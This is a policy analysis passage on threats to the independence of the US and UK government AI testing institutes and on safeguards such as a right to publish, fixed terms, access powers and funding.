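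All three models are Chinese, so the halt may in practice apply only to American ones, though its exact terms are not public. If so, the public can read about the weaknesses of foreign models but not of the models most Americans use. Even the reports on Chinese models may have become narrower. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in August that the latest ones left out censorship and propaganda. The administration had directed CAISI in its own AI plan to study both and to publish the results "as appropriate".

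A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help the next attacker, which is a reasonable argument for withholding the method but seldom for withholding the conclusion. AISI, the British institute, published findings on Anthropic's Mythos model within days.

### Burns's conflict and the political objection to him

The government does not appear to have published an ethics agreement for Burns or said whether he still owned shares in Anthropic. A proper assessment would have established what he owned, which of CAISI's decisions affected Anthropic, and how much of the job he could still do after selling any shares and recusing himself. He might well have failed it. American impartiality rules would normally have barred him from matters involving a company he had worked for in the past year unless the agency authorised him to take part, and Anthropic is one of the few companies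 whose models matter most to CAISI.

The published accounts suggest that the White House's objection was a political one. Anthropic had refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and in February the Pentagon effectively blacklisted the company. According to the Washington Post, the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked there. None of the accounts says that he refused to sell shares or to recuse himself. His time at OpenAI does not seem to have counted against him, and in July another former OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, was still CAISI's head of AI safety. (The comparison is imperfect, because Christiano had left OpenAI years earlier.)

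A president is entitled to want senior officials who support his policies. The Commerce Department did not claim that Burns had a conflict of interest; it said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. But the distinction matters for future candidates, because they can deal with a conflict by selling shares or staying out of decisions, but cannot change having once worked for a company the President dislikes.

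It also matters for the staff who remain. If they think Burns lost his job because of a link to Anthropic, they have a reason to judge its models harshly, or to keep quiet when one does well. That bias would not appear in any register of interests. A department can limit the damage by finishing its conflict assessment before anyone considers the politics, and by asking the same questions about every laboratory. In Burns's case, it would have been useful to ask whether the White House would have treated a recent xAI employee the same way.

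### The case for being close to the President

Some people think the move towards the White House could help CAISI. It might give the body more prominence and perhaps more money, according to the Associated Press. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions.

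The events of June support that argument, because CAISI had the technical knowledge but not the access, and people with access made the decision. When the White House later announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, it did not list CAISI among the agencies involved, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. A body's independence does the public little good if nobody consults it. Kate Bingham likewise valued her direct access to the Prime Minister at the Vaccine Taskforce.

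Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that it has altered any, but it has already muted some. Cairncross helped to stop the public reports, and the transferred staff will reportedly answer to him and one other official. CAISI's allocation in November was still $10 million a year.

Britain's experience suggests that a safety body can have access to the head of government and still publish its work. Ian Hogarth reported to the Prime Minister as AISI's chair, and Jade Leung advised a Prime Minister while she was the institute's chief technology officer, but AISI kept publishing. Access becomes a problem when the people who receive the advice can also stop the public from seeing the evidence behind it. CAISI would do well to meet regularly with officials at the White House while keeping its reports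 under the control of its own scientists.

### AISI's dependence on the laboratories

AISI has more money and staff than CAISI and publishes more, but its legal position is also weak. It is a directorate inside a government department, and no Act of Parliament establishes it. Ministers have changed its name and narrowed its work without needing new legislation, and in July 2026 the government broke up DSIT, its parent department.

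AISI's greater weakness is that it needs companies' permission to test their models. In the autumn, the White House asked laboratories to withhold new models from AISI, which delayed its access by 17 days. In early September, Anthropic had separately declined to let a British institute test its latest model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

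AISI has used that access well. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with several of their 2026 models listed multiple vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. But this also shows how much AISI would lose without access. If its staff find an embarrassing flaw, they must decide how bluntly to describe it, knowing that the company can refuse to supply its next model. AISI's director could feel that pressure even without owning any shares. There is no sign that the institute has softened a report for this reason, but an outsider would find it very hard to tell.

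CAISI is in the same position, and its official mission makes the difficulty worse. NIST describes it as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and research. CAISI needs good relations with companies to fill that role, but its work as a tester sometimes requires it to damage those relations.

Neither body needs permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute has published cyber results for two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and planned to test Kimi K3 once its weights were public. No laboratory can interrupt this work. However, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June, and CAISI judged it to be about as capable as an OpenAI model from the previous December. A body that could test only open models would be studying dangers about six months after they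 first appeared.

### A legal basis

Neither AISI nor CAISI has its main duties written into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a US House committee considered in June, would write CAISI's into law. According to Transformer, the bill would largely let CAISI continue its current work with more stability, which might help it recruit. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST.

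A law would make it much harder for a government to quietly abolish the body or hand its duties to someone else. But it would not make anyone listen to the results, and a general list of duties may not protect publication. Congress made the Pentagon's weapons-testing office responsible for live-fire testing in 1986, after army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about an armoured vehicle, but forty years later the Pentagon stopped the office's public reports (Defense News, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026).

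Legislation also does nothing about a leader's private interests. ARIA, the British research agency, has its own Act of Parliament, and its chair still accepted a job at Anthropic.

### A fixed term with removal only for cause

A director who can be dismissed only for a stated cause, such as misconduct or failure to do the job, can publish an unwelcome finding without expecting to lose the post for it. A fixed term alone gives little protection. President Trump dismissed David Huitema, the director of the Office of Government Ethics, despite his five-year term.

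This safeguard would have helped Burns only if he had already taken office, and it would not have helped Raman, who is an acting director. A government that dislikes the rule can appoint a compliant director, or leave the job empty and rely on acting directors. A law should also limit how long an acting director can serve, perhaps to six months.

In 2020 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution does not allow Congress to protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a financial regulator, from being dismissed without cause. CAISI's director is more junior and regulates nobody, so the ruling may not rule out a law protecting that post, but someone would probably challenge such a law in court. In Britain, AISI's director is a civil servant and a minister cannot simply dismiss him, though the department could move him to another job.

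Protection from dismissal can also keep a bad leader in office, so the grounds for dismissal should include hiding a financial interest and failing to take an agreed step to reduce a conflict, such as selling shares.

### Power to require access

If AISI had the legal power to demand models before release, which would require legislation, a laboratory would lose its easiest way of punishing a critical tester, withholding its models. The American order of 2 June kept submission voluntary, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, and asked companies for access up to 30 days before a wider release. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

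The power to order a company to hand over a model would be weaker in Britain than in the United States, because most of the leading companies are American. If the US government asked a company to withhold a model and the British government ordered the company to hand it over, the company might delay its British launch. British ministers would then face complaints from businesses that wanted the model, and might tell AISI to drop the demand.

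A law also can't easily compel full cooperation. Testers learn more when a company's engineers explain how the safeguards work and remove some of them for the test. A company that resented a legal order could supply the model and nothing else. AISI should try to keep its voluntary agreements and use a legal power only when a company refuses.

Such a power would also make the leader's own conflicts of interest more serious. A director who could order a laboratory to hand over an unreleased model could help an investor in a rival laboratory far more than a director who has to ask for it.

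### A right to publish

If CAISI's director had had a statutory right to publish, the order CAISI received in June would have been unlawful. Such a right seems the most useful safeguard for a body that cannot regulate, because publication is its main way of influencing a company or a government. Other safety agencies already publish their test results. The US road safety agency, for example, crash-tests cars and shares the data with the public, as the Associated Press pointed out.

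The right needs an exception for security, and officials will be tempted to stretch it. One solution is to let a minister or cabinet secretary remove dangerous details but not the overall conclusion, and to require written reasons for every removal. The body could then report that a model gave substantial help with a cyber-attack without publishing the instructions.

Even if the body has a right to publish its results, a company may refuse access if it expects bad publicity, so the right works much better alongside a power to require access. The leader may also choose not to publish. A director who hopes to work for a laboratory could decide that a result was too uncertain to release, without breaking any rule. A duty to publish within a set period, such as 30 days after a model's release, would reduce that discretion.

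### Secure funding

CAISI's $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press, whereas Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The difference seems to arise because Transformer also counted a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, which brought CAISI's money for the year to about $15 million. When the loan runs out, CAISI will lose a third of that unless Congress replaces it.

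Fifty employees who cost $200,000 each would use up the whole $10 million, leaving CAISI nothing for computing. A body with so little money is tempted to accept free computing time or borrowed staff from the companies it tests. Funding fixed for several years would reduce that temptation and make it harder to threaten the body with cuts after an unwelcome report.

The bill in the House would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most House spending rules allowed. A separate draft bill would authorise $100 million. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. The request may be sincere, since a respected government test could reassure OpenAI's customers. But the money should come from Congress, never from company gifts.

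However, more funding does not protect a body from orders. AISI's £66 million did not prevent the 17-day interruption, and an administration that can silence a body funded at $10 million can also silence one funded at $100 million.

### Several signatures on each evaluation

If three qualified people have to sign an evaluation, one biased or frightened person cannot soften it alone. The signatories should include someone who helped run the test and someone with no recent tie to the laboratory, and any of them should be able to attach a written disagreement. This is the only safeguard here that deals directly with a conflicted leader. AISI already has two directors, but that does not guarantee that both check each result.

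It is much less useful against pressure from above, because all three signatories may have the same boss. Joint assessments like the one of Kimi K3 may offer stronger protection, because when AISI and CAISI both hold the results, neither government can easily rewrite them without the other noticing. Kimi K3 was an easy case, since neither government had a reason to protect a Chinese company. Joint work on an American model would be a better test, but the White House could prevent it by asking the laboratory to keep AISI out.

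Requiring several signatures also takes time and skilled staff, and CAISI has few people to spare. It could limit the requirement to the most capable models and to any result that a senior official wants to change.

### Reports to the legislature

Lawmakers can make interference embarrassing. In a June letter, Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. The report on GLM-5.2 came out 12 days later, though there is no evidence that his letter was the reason. In an August letter, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the removal of Burns, the deleted web page and the block on reports. Budd and Khanna belong to different parties, which makes it harder to dismiss the complaints as partisan.

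But a letter cannot force a government to change course. CAISI still had no permanent director more than two months after Khanna's deadline of 1 September. British MPs have had trouble even arranging a meeting with AISI. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that his committee had requested a meeting in July and waited almost two months without confirmation. AISI had then offered a date when MPs would be away at their party conferences. The delay may have been innocent, since the government was reorganising departments and de Zoete had only just started, but the committee needed the evidence to finish an inquiry.

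A law requiring the body to report twice a year, and to appear within a month when a committee asks, would prevent that sort of delay. The report should list every evaluation the body has completed, including unpublished ones, and identify who decided to withhold those. A few committee members with security clearance could read the withheld evaluations in full. They would probably need their own technical adviser to assess the evaluations, and the adviser's ties to the laboratories would need checking too.
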